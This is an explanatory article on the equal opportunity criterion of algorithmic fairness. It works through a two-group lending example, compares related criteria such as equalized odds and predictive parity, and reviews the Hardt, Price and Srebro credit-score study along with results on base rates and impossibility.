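# Equal opportunity as a fairness criterion: true positive rates and the chances of qualified people

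## What the equal opportunity criterion measures

Equal opportunity is a statistical criterion of algorithmic fairness for judging systems that decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. A system meets it when it approves the same share of qualified people in every group. The groups are usually races or sexes, and "qualified" means that the person would in fact repay the loan, do the job or pass the course. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defined and named the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It is now standard in fairness audits and machine-learning courses, where people commonly take a failure to mean that qualified people have unequal opportunities.

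The 2016 paper uses "equality of opportunity" in its title and "equal opportunity" in its formal definition for the same criterion, and later writers use both terms. But equality of opportunity is also a moral and political ideal, much older than machine learning, about which philosophers hold several competing views. Using "equal opportunity" for the statistic and "equality of opportunity" for the ideal avoids confusion, because much of the dispute is about whether the statistic captures the ideal.

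### One lender, two groups

Suppose a lender has to decide on 200 loan applications. Each applicant belongs to a group, A, and has a true outcome, Y, which is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if the person would default. The lender's decision, Ŷ, is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The lender doesn't know Y when it decides, so it uses a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. It then approves everyone who scores above a threshold, such as 0.5. The base rate of a group is the share of its members for whom Y = 1.

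Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay. Group B also has 100, of whom 30 would repay. The base rates are therefore 0.6 and 0.3. The lender approves some people in each group and gets some of them wrong:

| | Group A, would repay | Group A, would default | Group B, would repay | Group B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| Refused | 12 | 24 | 15 | 65 |
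| Total | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Approved people who would repay are true positives, and approved people who would default are false positives. Refused people who would have repaid are false negatives, and refused people who would have defaulted are true negatives.

The true positive rate of a group is the share of its qualified members whom the system approves, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a), where a is the group. For group A it is 48 of 60, or 0.8. For group B it is 15 of 30, or 0.5. Equal opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues define it, holds when the two groups have the same true positive rate, and here the rates differ by 0.3. If the lender had approved qualified members of B at the same rate as those of A, 24 of them would have received loans instead of 15. People who use the criterion describe this result by saying that a qualified member of B is less likely to get a loan than a qualified member of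 A.

The calculation needs only each applicant's group, true outcome and decision. It does not use income, employment history or details of how the score is computed. It also leaves out applicants who would default, so the criterion places no constraint on decisions about them.

The false positive rate covers those people. It is the share of a group's unqualified members whom the system approves, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=a). For A it is 16 of 40, or 0.4, and for B it is 5 of 70, or about 0.07. Even respectable sources often get this rate wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides the false positives by everyone the system predicted to be positive. For the lender that gives 16 of 64 and 5 of 20, or 0.25 in both groups, which hides the fact that A's rate is more than five times B's. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) divides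 by the false negatives plus the true negatives. These are the people the system turned down, who include no false positives, so the result is not a share of anything. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) defines the rate correctly but swaps the two groups' figures. Its table yields 0.4 for one group and 0.2 for the other, and its text reverses them. It is safer to use the 2016 definitions, which condition on the true outcome throughout.

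### Neighbouring criteria

Hardt and colleagues derived equal opportunity from a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. When it holds, a person's group gives no further information about the decision once the true outcome is known. The lender doesn't meet this criterion, because both rates differ between its groups.

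Demographic parity holds when the system approves the same share of every group, whatever the true outcomes. The lender approves 64 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, so it does not satisfy demographic parity.

Predictive parity looks at the people who got loans and holds when the share of them who repay is the same in every group. The lender passes this one: 48 of 64 in A and 15 of 20 in B, which is 0.75 each time. (The Encyclopedia's version of the false positive rate is simply one minus this share. Anyone who equalised it would be enforcing predictive parity under another name.)

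Calibration is a property of the score, so it can't be checked from the table, which contains no scores. A score is calibrated if, in every group, a share s of the people with score s turn out positive. With a calibrated score, seven in ten applicants at 0.7 repay, whether they come from A or from B. Some authors use the word for a weaker condition. Garg and colleagues require only that people with the same score have the same probability of a positive outcome across groups, even if that probability differs from the score. They note that relabelling the scores turns the weaker property into the stronger one.

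So a single set of decisions can pass one reasonable-sounding test and fail three others. Such conflicts can arise with other numbers too, because when base rates differ between groups, equalized odds and predictive parity cannot both hold except in special cases.

The discussion so far assumes that "positive" means something good for the person. Hardt and colleagues describe Y=1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting or winning promotion. In criminal justice the labels are usually reversed. Y=1 means that a defendant would reoffend, and Ŷ=1 means that the system flags the defendant as dangerous and a judge may order detention. The people with a claim to the good decision are now those with Y=0, and the error that harms them is the false positive. Their release rate is one minus the false positive rate, so treating deserving people equally requires equal false positive rates.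 Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe this as equal detention rates among those who would not have committed a crime if released, and a University of Washington lesson calls it "predictive equality".

*Classification*, a chapter of a standard textbook that Hardt co-wrote, describes this inversion as a frequent source of confusion. The inversion also makes it harder to see the similarity between two well-known complaints. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. This is the same complaint as group B's, but it is expressed through a different error rate.

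### The reading in current use

The true positive rate has been interpreted in terms of individuals' chances since the criterion was introduced. In *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, the blog post that announced the work, Hardt (2016) described the central idea as giving individuals who merit a good result "an equal chance of being correctly classified", whatever their group.

Google's *Fairness* lessons, part of its public machine-learning course, explain the criterion in the same terms. In their example, a university has 80 majority-group candidates, 35 of them qualified, and 20 minority-group candidates, 15 of them qualified. The model admits 14 from the majority and 6 from the minority, all of them qualified. Since 14 of 35 and 6 of 15 are both 40 per cent, the lesson concludes that a qualified student in either group has a 40 per cent chance of admission. It calls equal opportunity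 arguably fairer in this case than demographic parity, which the model does not satisfy because it admits 17.5 per cent of all majority candidates and 30 per cent of all minority candidates.

Research on hiring has adopted both the measure and the language of opportunity. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), on software that employers use to sort job applications, includes the gap between two groups' true positive rates among its measures and calls it the "equal opportunity difference". In that paper, only the name presents the gap as a matter of opportunity. Narayanan (2025) makes this interpretation explicit in *Designing for Ethical AI*, a doctoral thesis on automated hiring tools. In Narayanan's hypothetical example, a model shortlists 180 of 230 qualified men and 120 of 210 qualified women, for rates of 0.78 and 0.57, and Narayanan calls the result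 "a core failure in providing equal opportunity". Narayanan also writes that the model picks out qualified women "21% less often", but the gap is 21 percentage points, and the women's rate is about 27 per cent lower than the men's. Elsewhere in the thesis, Narayanan warns in a table that the rate can mislead when groups differ in how risk is spread among their members, but does not apply this warning to the example.

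Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, is more guarded. Ahn describes a hypothetical selection system that recommends 180 of 200 qualified candidates from one group and 150 of 200 from another. Ahn calls the 15-point difference a "gap in opportunity" but adds that such a gap cannot by itself establish unlawful discrimination. An evaluator would also have to examine the actual eligibility criteria, the sample sizes and the statistical uncertainty, among other things. Ahn does not question whether the difference is a gap in opportunity.

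### The argument in five premises

Getting from "0.8 and 0.5" to "qualified members of B have less opportunity" takes an argument, and its users seldom write it out. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Conditioning on the true outcome removes the effect of different base rates.
2. The gap that remains is a difference in how the system treats the groups.
3. A group's true positive rate is the chance that its qualified members face.
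4. Equal chances for the qualified are what equality of opportunity requires.
5. The recorded outcome picks out the people who are in fact qualified.

The five premises together entail the conclusion, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. Even if one is false, the lender might still be treating group B badly in some way that the true positive rate does not measure.

The lender gave loans to 48 people in A who would repay and 15 in B, but A has twice as many such people, so comparing the raw counts is not fair. Dividing by the number who would repay, 60 in A and 30 in B, is meant to correct for this difference. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) presents this as an advantage over demographic parity, because a criterion that conditions on the true outcome does not penalise a system for a "legitimate correlation" between group and outcome.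 The division does correct for the number of qualified people, but a difference in base rates may also affect the scores those people receive.

If base rates play no part, it seems that the remaining 0.3 must come from something the lender did, such as holding B to a higher threshold or using a score that works poorly for its members. The second premise fails if a lender with accurate scores and a single threshold for everybody could produce the same gap. That can be checked with arithmetic, so this premise is easier to test than most claims about fairness.

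Writers move from rate to chance so quickly that the step is easy to miss. Strictly, the rate of 0.5 describes a group of thirty people, fifteen of whom got a loan. Hardt says that individuals should have an equal chance, and in the next sentence explains this, for loans, as a rate among the people who pay back. Google likewise goes from a 40 per cent acceptance rate to a student's 40 per cent chance. But a lender with a threshold doesn't choose among qualified applicants by lottery. An applicant from B with a score of 0.7 gets the loan and one with a score of 0.3 does not, though both would repay. It takes some argument to show in what sense each of them had a chance of one half.

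The fourth premise takes the argument from a statistical claim to a moral one, and an example in Google's fairness glossary shows how much depends on it. Two peoples from *Gulliver's Travels* apply to a demanding mathematics programme. The Lilliputians' schools teach plenty of mathematics, and 90 of their 100 applicants are qualified. The Brobdingnagians' schools teach none, and 10 of their 100 applicants are qualified. The university admits 45 of the qualified Lilliputians and 5 of the qualified Brobdingnagians, which is half of each group, so equality of opportunity is satisfied by the glossary's definition. Readers who think equality of opportunity concerns only how a university treats its applicants will agree with this result, while those who think it also covers the schooling that makes applicants qualified will find it absurd. Both views have a long tradition.

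The last premise is that the recorded outcomes are people's true outcomes. *Classification* describes the true outcome as giving "a sense of merit", because it sorts the population into strata with an equal claim to acceptance. The lender example stipulates who would repay, but a real lender has to rely on its files, which may record a default that was the bank's own error. It would also have no repayment history on the loan for the 12 people in A and the 15 in B whom it refused although they would have repaid. Those 27 people belong in the denominators of 60 and 30, and without them both true positive rates would be 1.

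## How Hardt, Price and Srebro argued for the criterion

In May 2016 a White House report called for "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring, but there was no accepted way to test whether a machine-learning system provided it. Hardt and colleagues proposed one that October. They first considered hiding race, sex and other protected attributes from the system, but rejected this because the remaining data usually reveal them. *Classification* uses web browsing as an example. Visiting pinterest.com was slightly correlated with being female at the time of writing, and a system that combines many such weak clues can often infer a person's sex. The other common proposal was demographic parity, and the 2016 paper presents equal opportunity and equalized odds as replacements for it.

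### The case against demographic parity

Suppose the lender from the earlier example approves 60 applicants in each group. It picks the 60 who would repay in A, but 60 of the 70 who would default in B. The approval rates are equal, so the lender satisfies demographic parity even though it has turned away every qualified member of B.

Hardt and colleagues point out that something like this can happen without ill will. A lender with plenty of data on A and hardly any on B can choose well in A and do little better than chance in B. If it picked 60 members of B at random, it would expect 18 to repay and 42 to default. *Classification* also describes a longer-term harm, using the example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in only one. The carelessly chosen employees will do worse on average, and the company will have given their group a bad track record.

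Equal opportunity only partly solves this problem. It rules out a lender that approves qualified people in A and only unqualified people in B. But suppose a lender approves 48 of the 60 repayers in A and none of the defaulters, then approves 80 members of B at random, which on average means 24 repayers and 56 defaulters. The true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups, so the lender passes even though it ignores qualifications in B. It would fail equalized odds, because its false positive rate is 0 in A and 0.8 in B.

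The other complaint is that demographic parity rules out a lender that makes no mistakes. Such a lender would approve 60 people in A and 30 in B, all of whom would repay. To comply, it would have to refuse 30 people in A who would repay, lend to 30 in B who would default, or do some of each. Hardt and colleagues say that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since it reproduces what actually happens. In his blog post, Hardt gives the example of heart failure, which is substantially more common in men than in women, so a good predictor of it will flag more men.

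The medical example is convincing partly because a diagnosis is not a benefit to be shared out, and nobody wants heart failure to be predicted equally often in both sexes if it does not occur equally often. Loans are more open to dispute. *Classification* reports that some defenders of demographic parity hold that all groups have an equal claim to acceptance. They could reply that a perfect predictor of repayment still passes on the effects of whatever made one group less able to repay. The objection to demographic parity therefore persuades only readers who already accept that the true outcome is a fair basis for lending.

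### Accuracy and the perfect predictor

A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity because it approves every qualified person, which makes the true positive rate 1 in every group. Hardt and colleagues also say that the criterion becomes easier to meet as a predictor becomes more accurate. The claim was attractive in 2016 because it meant that people building better models and people worried about discrimination wanted the same thing.

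The claim is true when prediction is nearly perfect. If the lender wrongly refuses no more than 2 per cent of the qualified members of any group, the gap cannot exceed 2 percentage points. When prediction is less accurate, improving it can widen the gap. If the lender bought data that helped only with group A, and so approved 57 of A's repayers instead of 48, its overall accuracy would rise, but the gap would grow from 0.3 to 0.45. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the same textbook, acknowledges that improving a classifier may leave a disparity in error rates unchanged or widen it.

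That chapter also describes a case in which people mostly default because they unexpectedly lose their jobs, one group holds more precarious jobs, and nobody can foresee the layoffs when the loan is made. More data would not equalise the error rates, because the information does not exist yet. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) gives a more extreme result. No predictor can satisfy equal opportunity and be more accurate than giving everyone the same answer for some populations in which the available features do not determine the outcome. The paper also states a condition under which this conflict cannot arise, so it is not the normal situation. But fairness and accuracy are guaranteed to be compatible only where perfect prediction is possible, which it is not in lending.

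Hardt and colleagues also had a practical reason for their choice. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and others had proposed treating similar people similarly, which requires someone to define how similar any two applicants are for the task at hand. The 2016 criterion uses the true outcome instead, and an outsider can use it to check a company that keeps its formula and training data secret.

### Adjusting a score after the fact

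The paper also gives a method for making an existing system meet the criterion by changing only how the lender turns scores into decisions. The lender needs past data on scores, groups and outcomes to set this up, but then needs only the score and group of each new applicant.

The first step is to draw a curve for each group, known as an ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal processing). The lender starts with a threshold so high that it approves nobody, which makes both the true positive rate and the false positive rate 0. As it lowers the threshold, more repayers and more defaulters get through, until it approves everybody and both rates are 1. Plotting the true positive rate upwards and the false positive rate to the right gives the curve. For group B it might run through these points:

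| Threshold | Approved, would repay (of 30) | Approved, would default (of 70) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 15 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 0.42 | 20 | 11 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 0.35 | 24 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 28 | 45 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, group A is at a height of 0.8 on its curve. Equal opportunity requires the two groups to be at the same height, so the lender can keep 0.5 for A and lower the threshold for B to 0.35. It then approves 24 of B's 30 repayers. The false positive rates still differ, at 0.4 and 0.26, which the criterion allows.

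The change adds nine people who repay and 13 who default. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense for a lender that gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default. Such a lender would give up the profit on four loans, out of an original 42. It might do better by raising A's threshold a little and not lowering B's as far. Hardt and colleagues use a computer to search for the shared true positive rate with the lowest cost. The search is easy because the cost is a convex function of the true positive rate, so it falls to a single lowest level and then rises.

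Equalized odds is harder to satisfy, because both groups must have the same false positive rate as well as the same true positive rate. Group A has a false positive rate of 0.4 and a true positive rate of 0.8. Group B's curve doesn't pass through that point, since its false positive rate is only 0.26 when its true positive rate is 0.8. Two groups' curves might meet only at their ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

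The lender can solve this by making some decisions at random. It could approve every member of B who scores above 0.42 and toss a coin for those between 0.10 and 0.42. That range contains eight repayers and 34 defaulters, so on average the lender would approve four of the repayers and 17 of the defaulters. Together with the 20 repayers and 11 defaulters already approved, this makes 24 repayers and 28 defaulters, and B's rates are now 0.8 and 0.4, the same as A's. The coin tosses make the lender's decisions about B as inaccurate as its decisions about A, so it approves ten more defaulters than under the equal opportunity solution and the same number of repayers.

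Equal opportunity doesn't require random decisions as long as the score is fine-grained enough for the lender to reach the required true positive rate in each group. If the lender's system outputs only yes or no, there is no threshold to move. To raise group B's rate to 0.8, the lender would have to approve 60 per cent of the group's refused applicants at random. On average, that would add nine repayers and 39 defaulters, three times as many defaulters as with the score.

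Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the most accurate that the data allow, no other system that meets the criterion, however it was trained, has a lower expected loss than this simple repair. They also prove a limit on how much an imperfect score can add to the loss. Among people in one group who share a true outcome, the share above a given threshold on the lender's score may differ from the share above it on the best possible score. If *d* is the largest such difference for any group, outcome and threshold, and the loss from each decision lies between 0 and 1, then the properly adjusted lender's score has an average loss per decision at most 2√2 × *d* higher than that of the best system that meets the criterion.

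These results compare only systems that satisfy the criterion, so an adjusted score can be optimal among them and still be poor, or much less profitable than the original. The method also sets different thresholds for different groups, which many people find unfair in itself.

### Who pays for the uncertainty

Before the adjustment, 15 members of B who would have repaid went without loans because the lender could not tell them from defaulters. Afterwards only six did, and the lender had 13 more defaults. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker. They think the burden belongs there because a lender can collect better data or build a better model, while a refused applicant can do neither.

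The incentive in the example depends on the 22 members of B who score between 0.35 and 0.5, nine of whom would repay. If the lender uses a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, it refuses all 22, and data that distinguished the nine from the other 13 would let it make nine profitable loans. Under equal opportunity it approves all 22, and the same data would let it avoid 13 defaults. So the criterion makes the data more valuable, but a lender looking for customers already had a reason to want them.

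The difference matters most for small groups. A company that cares only about profit may decide that learning to classify a small minority is not worth the expense, and refuse most of its members. Equal opportunity makes this neglect costly, but the cost grows with the size of the group, so neglecting a very small group may still be cheaper than learning to classify it. Equalized odds gives a stronger incentive because it limits the accuracy for every group to that of the worst-classified one. Poor data on a small minority therefore also make the company's decisions about the majority less accurate.

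The criterion does not guarantee that the company will invest. The company could also comply by raising the threshold for group A until A's qualified members do as badly as B's, and a lender that approves nobody also satisfies the criterion. The criterion permits these responses, although competition and the wish for profit discourage them.

Hardt, Price and Srebro's argument is about the company's incentives, but applicants have incentives too. *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome* (2018) models people who decide whether to make the effort to qualify, knowing how a firm will select among them. Under equal opportunity, but not under equalized odds, the model can settle into a state where one group makes less effort than the other. Equal opportunity is looser and costs the firm less, but it may do less to encourage people to become qualified.

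### The credit study

Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on American credit scores. They describe their data as 301,536 TransRisk scores from 2003, produced by the credit bureau TransUnion, for Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people. The scores range from 300 to 850. A person counted as a defaulter if they were at least 90 days late paying a debt on at least one account during the following 18 to 24 months.

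The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). The figure of 301,536 people needs correcting because it counts the original sample, which included many people with no score. The Federal Reserve's tables list 232,467 people with a score, of whom 200,437 also had an outcome. Of these, 174,047 belonged to one of the four groups: 133,165 white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian people. The sample is still large, and the correction doesn't threaten the results.

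Lenders commonly used a score of 620 as the cut-off for their best loan rates, and about 82 per cent of people with that score did not default. The study therefore imagines a lender for whom a loan is profitable when the chance of non-default is above 82 per cent. For such a lender, one default wipes out the gain from about four and a half good loans. The authors worked out the most profitable thresholds under five rules:

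| Rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit | Black non-defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per group, at the score where 82% do not default | 100% | Much less likely to qualify than others |
| Race-blind | The same for everyone | 99.3% | Much less likely to qualify than others |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, approving the same share of non-defaulters | 92.8% | As likely to qualify as others |
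| Equalized odds | Two per group, with random decisions in between | 80.2% | As likely as others, but all groups do slightly worse than under equal opportunity |
| Demographic parity | One per group, approving the same share of people | 69.8% | More likely to qualify than others |

Ignoring race costs the lender almost no profit but leaves Black people who would not default at a clear disadvantage. This disadvantage was the study's main evidence against race-blind lending as a standard of fairness. Equal opportunity removes it at a cost of 7.2 per cent of the maximum profit, compared with 30.2 per cent for demographic parity.

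Equalized odds costs 19.8 per cent, for the same reason as in the coin-tossing example. The scores predicted default best for white people. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that accuracy to refuse more white defaulters, so a white applicant who would default is less likely to get a loan than a minority applicant who would default. Under equalized odds this difference is unfair, so the lender must classify every group as badly as the group whose defaults are hardest to predict.

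*Classification* repeats the study assuming that a default costs six times what a good loan earns, and finds that the profit-maximising lender's true positive rate is twice as high for Asian people as for Black people. Under demographic parity, the false positive rate for Black people is more than three times that for Asian people. A lender following that rule would approve many Black applicants who go on to default, and a default harms the borrower as well as the lender.

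The profit figures depend on the score and the data used. Hardt and colleagues had only summary statistics, so they could move thresholds but could not train a new score with fairness in mind. *Classification* warns that this may make the fairness rules look more expensive than they need to be, and omits the profit figures. The ranking of the rules by profit can also change with the data. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive companion to the paper, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt simulate a bank that earns $300 on a good loan and loses $700 on a default. Their two groups are equally likely to repay but have differently distributed scores, and equal opportunity is slightly less profitable than demographic parity. In the real data, the Federal Reserve's tables show delinquencies of 90 days or more for 36.0 per cent of the Black people in the final sample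 and 13.9 per cent of the white people, a gap that is bound to make equal approval rates expensive for a lender.

The outcome in the study also differs from repaying a particular loan. The Federal Reserve counted trouble on any of a person's accounts, and its definition, quoted in *Classification*, included new debt-collection accounts and public records as well as late payments. Hardt and colleagues note that a score of 620 corresponded to only about a 2 per cent chance of default on an individual new loan. They chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but the "non-defaulters" in the table are people who kept all their accounts in order, and many of the people counted as defaulters would have repaid a new loan.

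The race data have gaps too. They came from applications for Social Security cards, which before 1981 offered only "White", "Black" and "Other". For people who applied only before 1981, the Federal Reserve used a statistical model to estimate who would have chosen one of the later categories, such as Hispanic or Asian. The comparison between Black and white people depends less on this model than the figures for Hispanic and Asian people do.

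### The authors' limits and the later textbook

Hardt and colleagues end with advice that people who use the criterion often leave out. They recommend choosing a reliable target variable, meaning the recorded outcome, and adjusting thresholds only when better features and more data are no longer available. They also say that meeting the criterion does not prove a system fair and that violating it does not prove a system unfair, partly because they prove that two quite different causal stories can produce exactly the same statistics. They count a gap among the "potential concerns that require further scrutiny", and they doubt that anyone can settle such concerns without studying the particular field.

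This fits poorly with the rest of the paper, which describes its aim as measuring and removing "discrimination" and defines a non-discriminatory predictor as one that satisfies the criterion. That definition supports the common reading of a gap in true positive rates as unequal opportunity, and a reader who stops there will take the gap as a finding of discrimination. The conclusion gives that reading very little support and presents the gap as a reason to investigate.

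By 2023, when Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan published *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the argument had become mainly cautious. They treat equal opportunity as a version of "separation", their name for equalized odds, that covers only one of the two error rates. In the chapter *Classification*, they still introduce separation as an answer to the careless employer who satisfies demographic parity. But they openly state the main objection, which is that when base rates differ, the most accurate predictor will generally have different error rates in different groups, and forcing them to be equal makes the predictor worse for some group than it needed to be. They reply that unequal error rates show which groups the mistakes harm, and that these may be groups that are already badly off.

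*Classification* makes a milder version of the incentive argument. In 2016 the pressure on companies came from having to satisfy the criterion, but *Classification* says that merely measuring and publishing error rates for each group can push decision makers to improve their data and models. *Relative notions of fairness* adds an argument about who should decide how much to spend on accuracy. Society usually leaves that to the lender, assuming that lenders and borrowers both benefit from sensible predictions. A disparity in error rates is a reason to defer to the lender less, because some of the money saved on prediction comes at the expense of one group.

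The same chapter calls equal error rates the hardest of the main criteria to connect rigorously to any moral idea, although it grants that they express a widely shared sense of fairness. It adds that finding a disparity does not by itself show what the remedy should be. If the base rates differ so much that better data could not close a large disparity, the chapter suggests that the lender may have to stop using prediction to make these decisions.

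## What conditioning on the true outcome does to base rates

The first premise holds for headcounts, because the true positive rate divides by the number of repayers in each group and so adjusts for one group having more of them. But if the scores are accurate probabilities, base rates also affect the scores that repayers get, and the division doesn't remove that effect.

### Approval rates with base rates taken out

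A group's approval rate depends on how many of its members are qualified and on how often the lender approves qualified and unqualified people:

approval rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The lender approves 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 of group A. With the same true and false positive rates in group B, where the base rate is 0.3, it would approve 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. Qualified people would have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so would unqualified people, but the approval rates would differ by 12 percentage points only because the base rates differ. Comparing true positive rates avoids mistaking this gap for unequal treatment.

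The lender's actual approval rates, 64 and 20 per cent, differ by 44 points. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) gives a formula that splits such a gap into three parts. The difference in true positive rates contributes 18 points, the difference in false positive rates 13, and the difference in base rates another 13. These figures come from starting with group A. Starting with B gives 9, 23 and 12 points, so there is no single answer to how much of an approval gap comes from the treatment of qualified people.

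Rivas and Frank also show that narrowing the approval gap can reverse the gap in true positive rates. They trained models to predict which people in a standard dataset of American adults earn more than $50,000. The models identified a larger share of high earners among men than among women, by 17 percentage points for a simple model and 9 for a small neural network. They then limited how far the average predictions for men and women could differ. The approval gap fell from about 18 points to between 9 and 10, and the true positive rate became higher for women, by 3 points in the simple model and 9 in the network. Results varied by four or five points across the three training runs, so the smaller reversal may be noise.

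In some cases, base rates have no effect on true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues point out that if a score has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same true outcome, every common threshold satisfies equalized odds. For equal opportunity, it is enough that the scores have the same distribution among qualified people. If 80 per cent of repayers and 40 per cent of defaulters in each group pass a test, a lender that approves everyone who passes has a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups, however many repayers each group contains.

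However, people who pass are more likely to repay in A than in B. In A, 48 repayers and 16 defaulters pass, so 75 per cent of those who pass would repay. In B, 24 repayers and 28 defaulters pass, so only 46 per cent would repay. A lender that wants accurate probabilities will therefore score these people at 0.75 in A and 0.46 in B. If it approves everyone above 0.5, it accepts the people in A who passed and nobody in B. The true positive rate is still 0.8 in A but drops to 0 in B, even though the test recognises repayers equally well in both groups.

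### The true positive rate of a calibrated score

The same thing happens, usually less drastically, with any calibrated score. Ten people with a score of 0.8 include eight repayers on average, and their scores also add up to eight. Adding up a group's scores therefore gives the number of its members who would repay, and adding up only the scores above the threshold gives the number of repayers whom the lender approves. If R is the score, t is the threshold and E stands for the average over a group, then:

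true positive rate = E[R × 1(R > t)] / E[R]

The term 1(R > t) equals 1 for people above the threshold and 0 for everyone else, so the numerator is the group's mean score with every refused person counted as zero. The denominator is the ordinary mean score, which is the base rate. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, use the related fact that precision, the share of approved people who are qualified, equals the mean score of the people approved. The numerator is therefore also the approval rate multiplied by the precision.

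With a calibrated score, anyone who knows the threshold and the distribution of a group's scores can calculate the group's true positive rate without data on who repaid.

Take a new lender whose calibrated score has only two values, 0.8 and 0.3, and who approves everyone with 0.8:

| | A, score 0.8 | A, score 0.3 | B, score 0.8 | B, score 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
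| Would repay | 48 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Decision | Approved | Refused | Approved | Refused |

The base rate is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The lender approves 48 of the 60 qualified people in A, a true positive rate of 0.8, and 16 of the 40 in B, a rate of 0.4. It uses the same threshold for both groups, and a score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of repayment in either group. The true positive rates differ because most of the people who repay in A have high scores, while most of those in B have low ones.

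In this example, looking only at qualified people does not reduce the difference between the groups. Among all applicants, the odds of having a high score are 60 to 40 in A and 20 to 80 in B, so A's odds are six times B's. Among qualified applicants, the odds are 48 to 12 in A and 16 to 24 in B, so A's are still six times B's. The odds are higher among qualified applicants than among all applicants, but by the same factor in both groups.

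To raise B's true positive rate to 0.8, the lender would have to approve 32 of B's 40 repayers. It already approves 16, so it needs 16 of the 24 repayers with a score of 0.3. It can't distinguish them from the 56 defaulters with that score, so it would have to approve two thirds of B's low scorers at random, or about 53 people, of whom about 37 would default. It would still refuse all of A's low scorers, who are just as likely to repay. The lender could instead equalise the rates by refusing half of A's high scorers.

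Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, explain why better data cannot make the groups' scores look alike. The mean of a group's true risks always equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates have different score distributions whatever information the lender uses. The information affects only how the scores are spread around that mean. If the lender knew nothing about its applicants except their group, it would score everyone in A at 0.6 and everyone in B at 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 would give true positive rates of 1 and 0. If it could predict perfectly, every score would be 0 or 1 and both rates would be 1. Real lenders are somewhere in between. (A gap can also arise when base rates are equal, if the scores are spread differently.)

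A gap in error rates is therefore poor evidence that the score works worse for one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of rearrest for a violent offence among defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were rearrested for such an offence. When the same threshold was applied to both groups, the false positive rate, which measures the errors that harm defendants, was much higher for Black defendants. But the scores ranked people about equally well within each group. Among Black defendants, a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not in 76 per cent of such pairs, compared with 75 per cent among white defendants.

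In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018), Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt give a minimum for the difference that base rates cause. They compare the average score of people in one group who share a true outcome with the average for everyone who has that outcome, then average these differences over the population. For the best score the data allow, this overall average is at least the share of the variation in outcomes that the data leave unexplained, multiplied by the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall rate.

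In the two-score example, assuming the scores are the best possible, these numbers are 0.76 and 0.1, so the minimum is 0.076, which is also the actual difference. Qualified people have an average score of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in B, and unqualified people average 0.45 in A and 0.33 in B.

Hardt argued in 2016 that equalized odds and equal opportunity would encourage companies to collect better data. A later result from Liu and colleagues shows which data would help. When they trained a model on more and more records of American adults' incomes, its calibration improved but the difference in average scores did not shrink. More records of the same kind only bring a model closer to the best possible score, which also has the difference. New kinds of information about each person can reduce the difference because they leave less of the outcome unexplained.

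### The impossibility results

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects base rates to the error rates with an equation that holds for any set of yes-or-no decisions, whether or not they come from a calibrated score. It follows from counting people. Suppose a group has N members and a base rate of p. The lender approves N × p × true positive rate qualified people. For each of them it also approves (1 − precision) / precision unqualified people, because that is the ratio of unqualified to qualified among the approved. Dividing the number of approved unqualified people by N × (1 − p), the number of all unqualified people, gives:

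false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

For group A of the original lender, this is 1.5 × 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.4. For group B it is 3/7 × 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.07. Both match the earlier table.

Suppose two groups have different base rates but the same precision and the same true positive rate. The equation then gives them different false positive rates, unless the lender approves no unqualified people or no qualified people. Predictive parity and equalized odds therefore conflict when base rates differ, except in such extreme cases.

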